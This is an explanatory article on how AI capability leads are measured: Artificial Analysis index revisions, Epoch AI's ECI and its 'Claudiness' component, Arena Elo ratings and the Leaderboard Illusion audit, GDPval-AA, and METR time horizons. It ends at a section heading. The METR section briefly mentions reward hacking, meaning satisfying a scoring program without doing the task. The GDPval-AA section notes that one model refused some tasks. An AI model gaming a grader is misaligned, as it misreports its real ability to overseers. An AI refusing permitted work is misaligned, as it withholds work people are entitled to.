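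The weights reflect a judgment about what matters, and AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, shows how much that judgment can affect a score. Part of its weight goes to the share of questions a model answers correctly. The rest rewards a low hallucination rate, which is how often the model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. On version 4.3, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 6 points more than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51%. At a weight of 5%, that drop added 2 points, which is a third of the gain and slightly more than Astra's 19-point improvement on Terminal-Bench 4.0 contributed. Users benefit when a model declines questions it would get wrong, but someone who wants to know which lab has the most capable model might give this component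 no weight.

### Why the tests keep changing

A saturated test keeps its full weight in an average but adds almost the same number of points to every leading model's score. Artificial Analysis therefore has to replace tests as models improve. It dropped IFBench, a test of following instructions, from version 4.1 because it no longer separated the best models. It removed GPQA Diamond for the same reason in version 4.2, on 4 September 2026. Version 5.0 removed GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR and Humanity's Last Exam, and replaced CritPt with a harder set of physics problems. No test from version 4.1 remains in version 5.0 in the same form.

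Replacing a benchmark can change both a model's index score and how far later models can exceed it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 91.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, so at a weight of 10%, no later model could gain more than 0.9 index points over it on that test. The same model scored 52.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has harder tasks and a different harness. The switch lowered Fable 5.1's total by almost 4 points and raised the maximum gain for later models to 4.8 points.

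Artificial Analysis also wants to make the index harder to game. It doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers to 40% in version 4.2, then raised it to 45% in version 4.3.

These revisions have become frequent. Artificial Analysis used eight versions of its index between June and November 2026, counting small patches. It held back changes during the summer's major model launches to keep the index stable, then decided not to wait for version 5.0 because the frontier was moving too fast.

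### Why 63 and 65 are not two points apart

Claude Opus 5 scored 63 on version 4.1.1 of the index in August 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on version 5.0 in November. Anthropic's improvement over those three months was much larger than the 2-point difference suggests, because the newer version gives lower scores. Fable 5.1 scored 66 on version 4.1.1 and, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*, 49 on version 5.0 at the same maximum effort setting. It was therefore 3 points ahead of Opus 5 on the older version and 16 points behind Fable 5.2 on the newer one. These two gaps can't be added to get the total improvement, because a point on one version isn't equivalent to a point on the other.

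Scores also fell sharply between versions 4.1.1 and 4.3. The next table compares the scores Artificial Analysis published on 1 September with those in its version 4.3 announcement later that month.

| Model (maximum effort) | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 | −13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | −12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62 | 50 | −12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 | −14 |

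Both versions rank the four models in the same order, and Fable 5.1's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol grew only from 5 points to 6. The January 2026 revision changed the level of the scores even more. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked* reports that the top score fell from 73 to 50 when version 4.0 replaced the previous version. A trend line through headline scores from different versions would show a false decline in AI capability that month.

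A minor update to a composite index can change a model's score by two points, as much as the apparent lead of a model scoring 65 over one scoring 63. Opus 5 scored 61 in July, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. In August, Artificial Analysis changed the AI models that grade three of the tests, updated τ³-Banking, and reported a score of 63 for Opus 5. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7.

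When the lead is small, the weights alone can decide who has it. The models and scores in this table are invented:

| | Agents or knowledge work | Coding | Science | General | Total, 4.1 weights | Total, 5.0 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 72 | 55 | 50 | 60 | 60.48 | 59.25 |
| Model B | 60 | 60 | 55 | 65 | 59.70 | 60.00 |

Model A leads by 0.78 points under the category weights of version 4.1, but model B leads by 0.75 points under those of version 5.0. Model A's strength is in agentic work, whose weight fell from 34% in version 4.1 to 25% in version 5.0.

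Replacing an index's tests can change a lead far more than reweighting them. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 tied at 53 points on version 4.3 of the index. On version 5, Astra scores 57 (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*), 8 points ahead of Fable 5.1. The models hadn't changed, but tests making up half of the index's weight had been replaced. If the two models' results on the other half stayed about the same, Astra's average advantage over Fable 5.1 would be about 16 percentage points larger on the new tests than on the ones they replaced (8 / 0.5). A small part of the shift may come from patch 5.0.1, which regraded the physics problems and applies to Astra's score but not to Fable 5.1's.

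Fable 5.1's score also depends on the effort setting, ranging from 58 to 66 on version 4.1.1 and from 38 to 50 on version 5.0. Its best result on version 5.0 came from the second-highest setting.

Estimating a lead in months therefore requires scores and a rate of progress from the same version of the index. These can be hard to get because retesting old models costs money. On 2 November 2026, 87 of the models in Raschka's gallery had a page on the Artificial Analysis site, but only 15 had a score on version 5.0. For this reason, Raschka keeps the older scores in separate fields, each with its version and date.

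### How Epoch AI fits the ECI

The ECI puts old and new models on one scale, even when they have no test in common. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible scores.

The fit estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope α for each benchmark. The logistic curve described in the section on single benchmarks, with steepness α, then gives a model's expected score on a benchmark.

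A computer starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. Over a few seconds, it adjusts them all together to minimize the sum of the squared differences between expected and actual scores, with a penalty for extreme values. The sum leaves out tests a model has not taken, so the model neither gains nor loses points for them.

The fit can compare models that never took the same test, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are two benchmarks, one easy and one hard, both with a slope of 1, and the easy one has a difficulty of 0. Model R took both tests. It scored 73% on the easy one, which puts its capability at 1, and 27% on the hard one, which puts that benchmark's difficulty 1 unit above R's capability, at 2. Model P took only the easy test and scored 88%, so its capability is 2. Model Q took only the hard test and scored 50%, so its capability is also 2. The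 fit therefore ranks P and Q as equal, and only R's two results make that comparison possible. With real data, many models link the benchmarks in this way, and the fit finds the values that best match all the scores together.

An error in a link affects every comparison that relies on it. This is one reason Epoch AI gives an ECI score only to models with results on at least four benchmarks. It also runs some benchmarks itself and collects results from independent leaderboards, since labs may publish only flattering scores. Epoch AI says developers of open-weight models seem to train for benchmarks more aggressively, which could make these models' lag behind closed models look smaller than it is.

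### The anchors

The scores alone cannot fix the scale. Adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the expected scores unchanged. So does dividing all capabilities and difficulties by some number and multiplying all slopes by it. The paper removed this freedom by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old language test, to 0 and its slope to 1. For the published index, Epoch AI instead fixes the two anchor models at 130 and 150:

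ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (C of GPT-5 − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet).

In the paper's units, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 had 2.65. Those models score 130 and 150 on the ECI, so one unit equals about 24 ECI points. OpenAI's o3, at 2.51, converts to 146.7, and Epoch AI has since listed it at 147.06. The paper estimates that the frontier advances 0.55 units a year, which converts to 13 ECI points, with a 95% interval from 11 to 16.

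The two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, set both the size of an ECI point and the level of the scale. If new data made the underlying distance between them 10% larger, every other gap would shrink by about 9% in ECI points. The yearly rise would shrink by the same proportion, so a lead measured in months would not change. With a fixed-weight average, the lead in months can change, because a new set of tests can change the gap between two models and the rate of progress by different amounts.

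### Weights without a committee

Nobody at Epoch AI sets the weight of each benchmark, but the fit gives them weights all the same. Least squares weights each benchmark's evidence about a model by the square of α × p(1 − p), the steepness of the curve at the model's expected score p. With equal values of α, a benchmark on which a model scores 50% counts about 28 times as much as one on which it scores 95%:

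(0.5 × 0.5)² / (0.95 × 0.05)² ≈ 28.

Saturated tests therefore lose influence over the leading models without anyone removing them, and they continue to help separate weaker ones.

The choice of benchmarks still affects the index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, even though the questions would be the same. The set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and it leaves out tests that produce Elo ratings because the curve needs scores between 0 and 1. The paper also warns that the difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, since few models have done well on them and most of the data come from the flat bottom of the curve.

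Google DeepMind paid for the paper and employs two of its five authors, Samuel Albanie and Rohin Shah. The other three work at Epoch AI. This is a conflict of interest because the method ranks Google's models against its competitors'. The formula is the same for every lab and the code is public, so the main opportunity for bias is the choice of benchmarks. The results, which put OpenAI's GPT-5 first, show no obvious sign of bias.

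### The general factor and "Claudiness"

A single number makes sense only if models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* tested this in late 2025 with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. The method then finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on.

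The analysis covered benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. Where a model had results at several reasoning settings, Epoch AI used the best result. It filled in missing scores from the five most similar models. This may have made the data look more orderly than they are, because a model with an unusual profile gets its missing scores from more typical models.

The first component, which Epoch AI calls general capability, captured about half of the variation. All its main weights are positive and of similar size, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4, so it is close to a simple average of the benchmark scores.

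The next component was only slightly larger than what random data of the same shape would produce. These benchmarks account for most of it:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Agentic office work | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Using a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Using a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Playing a factory-building game | 0.33 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |
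| VPCT | Judging physics from pictures | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | −0.26 |

A model scores high on this component if it is better at agentic tasks and worse at vision and mathematics than other models of the same general capability. The component is called "Claudiness" because Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, had the five highest values. OpenAI models, including GPT-5, had the five lowest.

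*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found a similar pattern by comparing models' actual scores with those their capability predicted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test. Several Claude models scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which tests multimodal ability, while Gemini models scored higher than predicted.

### Does a single number underrate Anthropic?

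If Anthropic concentrates on agentic coding and the ECI leans towards mathematics and reasoning, the index will understate how good Claude models are at agentic coding. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can receive a low ECI despite being very capable in its field. It gives the example of a model with a general ECI of 155 that does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with an ECI of 160. Five points equal about four months of progress at the current pace, so a lab could trail on the general index while leading in its specialty.

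The June 2026 results fit this argument. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis index, which gives half its weight to agentic tasks, and GPT-5.5 scored 55. On the ECI, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro were less than a point apart. The comparison is imperfect because the ECI result is for GPT-5.5 Pro rather than GPT-5.5. The Artificial Analysis index also largely leaves out vision, which was a weakness of earlier Claude models.

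According to the paper, one dimension fits the data well. It tested how closely its formula's predictions matched actual benchmark scores using R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions explain. R² averaged 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. The fitted capabilities also predicted the time horizons measured by METR with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data. The Claude-like component, by contrast, was barely distinguishable from noise.

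Whether an index underrates a model also depends on what the model is used for. An index that puts Claude too low for a software company may put it too high for someone who wants to analyse video. Epoch AI's separate indices for mathematics and software engineering address this directly, but their estimates are noisier. To be included in one of these indices, a model must score between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in that domain.

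The Claude models' profile of strengths and weaknesses can also change. Very hard mathematics was a relative weakness in the 2025 data, but in June 2026 Fable 5 reached 88% on FrontierMath Tier 4, ahead of GPT-5.5. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beats Fable 5.1 on version 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis index, which gives even more weight to agentic tasks than version 4.1 did. The 2025 analysis is therefore weak evidence that the ECI still underrates Anthropic, though it is good evidence that a single number can hide a lab's specialty.

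### "Deep" and "contingent" explanations

One dimension might capture so much for two different reasons. In what Epoch AI calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability gets better results on all of them. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate and each takes its own work, but scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things and labs work on all of them at once.

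AI has looked specialised at some times and general at others. DeepMind's AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models had only learned to predict the next word of ordinary web text, yet they outperformed specialised systems on one language task after another.

If the deep explanation is right, a lab that is three months ahead on an index is probably also ahead on untested tasks. If the contingent explanation is right, the lab's lead covers only the tested tasks and others it has trained for, and a rival could be ahead on the rest.

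Epoch AI treats Claudiness as a little evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic's work on agentic coding had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It considers the labs' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, because a lab would have less reason to buy practice tasks for each industry if skills transferred freely. But this isn't conclusive either, since specialised data might also improve performance on other tasks.

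One possible test is to give models an unusual benchmark that none of them has trained for and check whether the results follow general capability. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they cannot be sure which tasks are unusual. There is also a selection effect. Benchmarks attract attention when the best models fail them, so a collection of well-known "unusual" tests would make models look less general than they are.

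### Indices with more than one dimension

Comparing models with people makes the limits of a single scale easier to see. Most people solve nearly all the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 but do little better than chance on GPQA, while for many models it is the other way round. No single ranking of test-takers can fit both results. A four-axis version of the ECI, fitted in August 2026 with human groups included as test-takers, replaces the one capability with four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄. Each benchmark has its own weights a₁ to a₄ for these abilities, a difficulty d and a floor f for the score that guessing would earn:

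expected score = f + (1 − f) / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d))).

The four axes come out of the fit without names, and the benchmarks that depend on each suggest what it represents:

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI-1 and 2, VPCT | Probably above the average person, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, biology and chemistry questions | Above every human group |
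| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | About level with a skilled generalist |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Unknown, since no frontier model has taken the main tests |

The four-axis version predicted held-out scores much better than a single axis did. Part of that improvement comes from including people in the data, because their strengths differ greatly from the models'. So the improvement doesn't show that comparing different labs' models requires four axes.

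The extra detail is also harder to estimate. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, and an average test-taker has about six, which is very little data for estimating four abilities. Repeated runs of the fit produced different axes until it included the assumptions that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that each new model in a family is probably better than the previous one. Even then, four runs in ten placed the human groups and 18 older or small models differently on the agentic axis, although the results for frontier models held. The assumption about model families is reasonable for studying trends but less suitable for measuring a lead, because it favors a newly released model before the test results are in.

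Artificial Analysis data have far fewer gaps. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) used a 6 July 2026 copy of the company's leaderboard to test whether "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid work, measure something that academic tests do not. The main analysis covered 96 model configurations (each a model at one effort setting) with scores on all 12 benchmarks. Zhu set the hypotheses and thresholds in advance.

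The first test looked for groups of benchmarks that rise and fall together. It found a single factor under a standard rule that keeps only factors stronger than those in random data. When the analysis was forced to use three factors, the strongest accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks share. The four economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had chosen.

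The second test hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A plain average of those eleven explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small but statistically clear, and the academic benchmarks showed a similar one. The improvement appeared only with linear prediction methods, which fitted best. With decision-tree methods, the single average did better than the three factors. Zhu concludes that a single index captures most of what distinguishes models but misses some useful information, which is a reason to publish the separate scores alongside it.

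Zhu also found that a model's release date explains about half of the variation in the general factor. Adjusting for date reduced the factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the size of the drop is very uncertain because there were so few models. A leaderboard that includes models from many months therefore largely ranks them by age.

A single index that fits the data well across all models can still be a poor guide to which of two current models is better at a particular job. Suppose, with invented numbers, that general capability varies across all models with a standard deviation of 15 points, and that specialisation in a given field adds or subtracts 3. General capability then explains 96% of the variation in that field (225 / 234). But two rival labs' newest models may be only 1 point apart in general capability, so the difference in their specialisation will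 often be larger than the general gap and can easily reverse it. The index can still be an excellent measure of how far AI has come in two years.

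## Preference arenas and Elo ratings

Benchmarks need a grading rule, but many everyday requests, such as help with a wedding speech, have no single right answer. In a preference arena, the person who made the request decides which of two answers is better. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the best-known arena in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became LMArena and is now a company called Arena. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) wrote that people were using its scores to evaluate billions of dollars of investment.

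### From votes to ratings

A user types a request and gets answers from two anonymous models. The user votes for the better answer or calls a tie, and then sees the models' names. By 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) had collected 9.2 million votes on 427 text models.

Ranking models by the share of votes they win would favor those that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which predicts how often model A beats model B from the difference between their ratings, RA and RB:

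P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(RA − RB)/400)).

Arena calculates the ratings that make the recorded votes most likely. Many people call these Elo ratings, after the chess system that uses the same curve. The chess system adjusts two players' ratings after every game, whereas Arena fits its ratings to all the votes at once.

| Rating gap | Predicted share of wins for the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
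| 10 points | 51.4% |
| 30 points | 54.3% |
| 100 points | 64.0% |
| 200 points | 76.0% |
| 400 points | 90.9% |

A 30-point Elo lead means winning about 54 comparisons out of 100. A 120-point lead means odds of 2 to 1, and every further 120 points doubles the odds again. *General capability* points out that these odds form a scale with a real zero and equal steps. But they measure only how often a model wins, so a model that beats its rival 1,000 times for every loss is not necessarily 1,000 times as good at the task.

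The method can compare models that have never been compared directly. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, the formula predicts that A will beat C 76% of the time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025), a critical study of the arena, explains that this depends on several assumptions. If A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, A must also tend to beat C. The battles must also be a fair sample, and enough of them must link the models together.

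The number of votes limits how precise an Elo rating can be. After n votes against evenly matched opponents, a model's rating has a standard error of about 347/√n points, which is 3.5 points for 10,000 votes. In December 2025, LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) listed margins of ±7 points for models with about 14,000 votes. The top two models, from Google and xAI, were 10 points apart, which is about the smallest gap that can be distinguished from zero with margins of that size.

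### What moves a vote besides ability

A vote records which answer one user preferred. Crowd votes in the arena's first year agreed well with those of expert raters, so they carry information about quality. But on ordinary requests both answers are often good enough, and users choose by taste. Users can also miss an error in an answer that reads well. Longer answers, neat headings and a warm or flattering tone can win votes without the model being more capable. The mix of users also affects the results, because programmers and novelists ask for different things.

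Some biases come from how the site collects votes. In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary chats into battles between two random models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that votes in these battles favored the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term to the rating formula for each bias so that these advantages no longer count as ability.

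The correction for style, which the operators introduced in August 2024, works the same way. The fit estimates how many points, S, the differences in length and formatting between two answers are worth:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(RA − RB + S)/400)).

Suppose model A leads model B by 20 Elo points before correcting for answer length, and A always writes the longer answer. If the longer answer wins 55% of the votes between equally good models, length adds 35 points to A's lead, so B leads by 15 points after the correction.

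When the operators first applied the correction, the small models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most frontier models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had a much larger effect than formatting.

The correction can only remove the effects of features it measures, so a flattering tone still helps a model's rating. It can also overcorrect, since some long answers win because they cover more of the question. In August 2025, Arena switched its search leaderboard to the ordinary formula while it studied how style affects votes there.

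### Different leaders on different leaderboards

The table shows each lab's best model on three Arena leaderboards, all dated 22 November 2026.

| Lab | Text, all requests | Text, software and IT | Coding Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1,527 (Gemini 4 Carbon) | 1,549 (Gemini 4 Carbon) | 1,327 (Gemini 4 Neon) |
| Meta | 1,512 (Muse Wonder) | 1,545 (Muse Wonder) | At most 1,229 |
| Anthropic | 1,507 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 1,540 (Claude Opus 4.7) | 1,487 (Claude Fable 5.2) |
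| OpenAI | At most 1,493 | 1,531 (GPT-6.1 Sol) | 1,313 (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

Google leads Arena's (2026) ranking for all text requests and its separate ranking for software and IT requests, though its lead in the second is only 4 points. OpenAI has no model in the top 15 for all requests. The ratings of these 15 models are so close that the first should beat the last only 55% of the time.

Anthropic's top model leads the best model from any other lab by 160 points on Arena's *Coding Index* (2026). The index draws on more than a million sessions in which models worked as agents on users' own projects. Arena measures whether the model completed the task, whether the user praised it or complained, how well it took direction and how reliably it used the command line. The win-rate formula doesn't apply to the 160 points because users didn't vote between two answers.

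### The Leaderboard Illusion

In April 2025, Singh and colleagues published an audit of Chatbot Arena, as it was then called. They combined data on 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers. To find models that labs were testing in secret, they collected 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, a lab that competes on the leaderboard.

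The audit's main finding was that labs could enter several unreleased versions of a model under code names and publish only the score of the version they chose to release. It found 27 private versions from Meta in the period shortly before Llama 4's release, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on the separate leaderboard for images.

The best of several noisy scores is usually too high. A rating based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points. If a lab enters 27 identical copies of a model, the highest-rated copy will on average score about 13 points above its true rating. For comparison, Google's current lead over Meta on the text leaderboard is 15 points.

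To test this on the real arena, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena correctly objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error, but a lab that can publish the higher of two such scores still gains four places.

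The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it and gave inconsistent figures, a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena replied that the result depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the simulated models varied. It estimated that 50 tests with 3,000 votes would add about 11 points, which is close to what luck alone would produce, and that this gain would shrink to zero as new votes came in.

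Real differences between versions can add much more. If the true ratings of the 27 versions vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, choosing the best one gains about 42 points, and about 38 of those would remain however many new votes were collected. LMArena considers this a benefit because the arena helps labs find their best models. But voters' favorite version may not be the most capable, so the gain can still mislead people who use ratings to measure a lead in capability.

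Llama 4 Maverick is the best-known example. In April 2025, Meta advertised a second-place arena score for a version tuned to please users in conversation, but released a different version to the public. LMArena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later said in an interview that the released version ranked lower because it had no such tuning (quoted in Willison, 2025). The released version was in 260th place in November 2026.

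The audit also found that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the arena's data, which labs can use for training. When the researchers raised the share of arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The arena data helped little on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 requests with an AI judge, so the experiment does not show how much the model would have gained with human voters.

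LMArena denied favoring large labs. It said that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that Cohere itself had tested nine since January 2025. It also objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and put their share at 40.9%. These two figures differ mostly because they define "open" differently. In the audit, fully open-source models account for 8.9% and open-weight models for another 29.7%, a total of 38.6%.

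Since September 2025, LMArena has marked a model's score as "preliminary" if the model was in the arena anonymously before its release. The label stays until enough new votes have come in. This deals with lucky scores, but a lab can still choose the version that voters like best. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every private result permanently, but its policy was to publish results only for publicly available models.

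The operators also made the votes more reliable in 2025. In July they strengthened two filters. One keeps only a limited number of votes on each heavily repeated request, which discards about 10% of all votes. The other acts against users who try to make a model reveal its name. That month they also gave more weight to battles involving models that appear less often. In September they began removing votes from users with abnormal voting patterns.

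### Why ratings convert poorly into months

The top text rating rose from 1,491 on 5 December 2025 to 1,527 on 22 November 2026, or about 3 points a month. The November ratings alone give a similar pace, with Claude Opus 4.6, from February, at 1,503 points and Gemini 4 Carbon, from October, at 1,527. At 3 points a month, Google's 15-point lead over Meta equals five months, but the Elo formula predicts that voters will prefer Google's model in only 52 of 100 comparisons. If both ratings have a margin of ±7 points, the lead could range from under two months to more than eight.

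Ratings have risen much faster on the leaderboard for web development. The top score was 1,511 on 9 January 2026 (LMArena, *WebDev Leaderboard*, 2026), and by 19 June Claude Fable 5 had a score of 1,654 (Arena, 2026). At that rate of 27 points a month, a 15-point gap would equal a lead of 17 days instead of five months.

One likely reason for the difference is that many text requests are too easy to separate strong models. Users of the web development arena compare finished websites, and Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* notes that they also see applications with errors. In the text arena, only 5.5% of requests met Arena's standard for expert-level difficulty in November 2025. Suppose model A wins 80% of comparisons on those requests and half of the rest. Its lead would be 241 points on the expert requests but only 11 or 12 overall.

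The order of models on the text leaderboard fits this explanation. Claude Opus 4.6 is one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, even though Anthropic released Fable 5.2 nine months later and it leads the Coding Index by 107 points. OpenAI's GPT-5 led the ECI in 2025, but on Arena's text leaderboard it ranks 113th at high effort, 12 places below a version of ChatGPT-4o from March 2025. Someone who measured OpenAI's progress by these ratings would conclude that its models got worse that year.

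Measuring the lead by how long a rival takes to catch up is also unreliable when scores are so close. In the November ratings, the first Google model to pass Opus 4.6 was Gemini 4 Argon, which joined the leaderboard on 30 September, almost eight months after Anthropic's model. But Gemini 3.8 Flash had come within 5 points of Opus 4.6 four weeks earlier, so counting a 5-point gap as a match shortens the estimated lead by about four weeks.

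Comparisons between dates are also uncertain because ratings are relative, so a rating of 1,500 does not represent a fixed level of ability. The voters and their requests change as well. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from battles within ordinary chats, which tend to involve longer and harder requests and more coding. Such a change can raise or lower a model's rating even if the model stays the same.

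### Elo ratings for professional work

The same scoring method can measure professional work instead of everyday chat. GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average, and models must produce finished work such as documents, spreadsheets and presentations. According to Epoch AI, a human expert compares each result with a professional's work on the same task, without knowing which is which.

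Artificial Analysis runs its own version, GDPval-AA, which was the most heavily weighted test in version 4.1 of its index. It has 220 tasks, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. In one, the model has to draw a stage plan for a touring band, with the right microphones and loudspeakers for each musician. AI judges compare two models' work without knowing which model produced which, and Artificial Analysis converts the results into Elo ratings.

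AI judges can examine long documents far more cheaply than experts, but they may have the same biases or blind spots as the models they judge. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports that the first version used a single judge, Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Version 2, from June 2026, uses a rotating panel of frontier models, which makes one lab's preferences less likely to decide the result.

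In June, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5 a rating of 1,818 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a rating of 1,531. With a gap of 287 points, the judges should prefer Fable 5's work about 84% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 replaced Fable 5 on tasks that Fable 5 refused. This substitution probably did not create the lead, because Opus 4.8 scored only 1,638 by itself.

The scale set human performance at 1,000, so the formula also predicts that Fable 5 would beat the human work 99% of the time. This prediction is less reliable than the one about GPT-5.5. A few unusual verdicts can move the rating a lot when one side wins nearly every comparison, and the judges are AI models rather than the experts who would normally assess such work.

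Version 2 lowered the ratings without changing the leads much. On the old scale, Artificial Analysis rated Opus 4.8 at 1,890 and GPT-5.5 at 1,769. On the new scale, both ratings were about 245 points lower. The gap between them shrank from 121 points to 107, which reduced Opus 4.8's predicted win rate against GPT-5.5 from 67% to 65%.

The scale has since changed again, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fixed at 1,600. In November, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 1,866, Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1,857 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1,856. Their margins of error are about ±26 points, so any of the three could be the best. Gemini 4 Carbon, which leads Arena's text leaderboard, is 14th with 1,733. The formula predicts that it would lose to Opus 5.5 about two times out of three on these tasks but win slightly more than half of their comparisons in the text arena.

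## Task time horizons

A time horizon is measured in human working time, whereas Elo ratings and index scores have no unit outside their own scales. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives each model's horizon at two success rates, 50% and 80%. The 80% horizon is shorter because the model has to succeed more often.

A time horizon of 12 hours is easier to picture than an ECI score of 160, but one lab's measured lead over another depends heavily on the success rate used to define the horizon. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was more than four months ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at a 50% success rate, but only 11 days ahead at 80%.

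### How METR measures a horizon

Version 1.1 of METR's task suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. A program scores every attempt as a success or a failure. Each task has to be a single piece of work that is hard to split up, so METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

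METR measures the length of a task by paying skilled professionals, who have about five years of experience on average, to complete it as quickly as they can. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that a task typically gets about four attempts. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful attempts of one, two and four hours give a length of two hours. It had no usable times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

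The AI model then gets the same instructions, plus tools and a harness that METR chooses after trying the model on a separate, smaller set of tasks. It usually attempts each task six to eight times. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, which means satisfying the scoring program without doing the task.

METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If a task takes a person time t, the model's predicted chance of success is

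p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(ln h − ln t))).

Here h is the 50% horizon, since p is one half when t equals h. The slope b describes how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. For each model, METR finds the h and b that make the model's record of successes and failures most likely. Many tasks belong to families of similar tasks, and METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the size of its family so that large families don't dominate.

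Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/b).

At 80%, this becomes

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/b).

The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon when the slope is 1, and a sixteenth when the slope is 0.5.

A time horizon measures task difficulty, though people often take it to be the time that an AI can work by itself. Models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A 50% chance of success at a given task length is an average, and the chance can vary widely between tasks of that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

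### Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2

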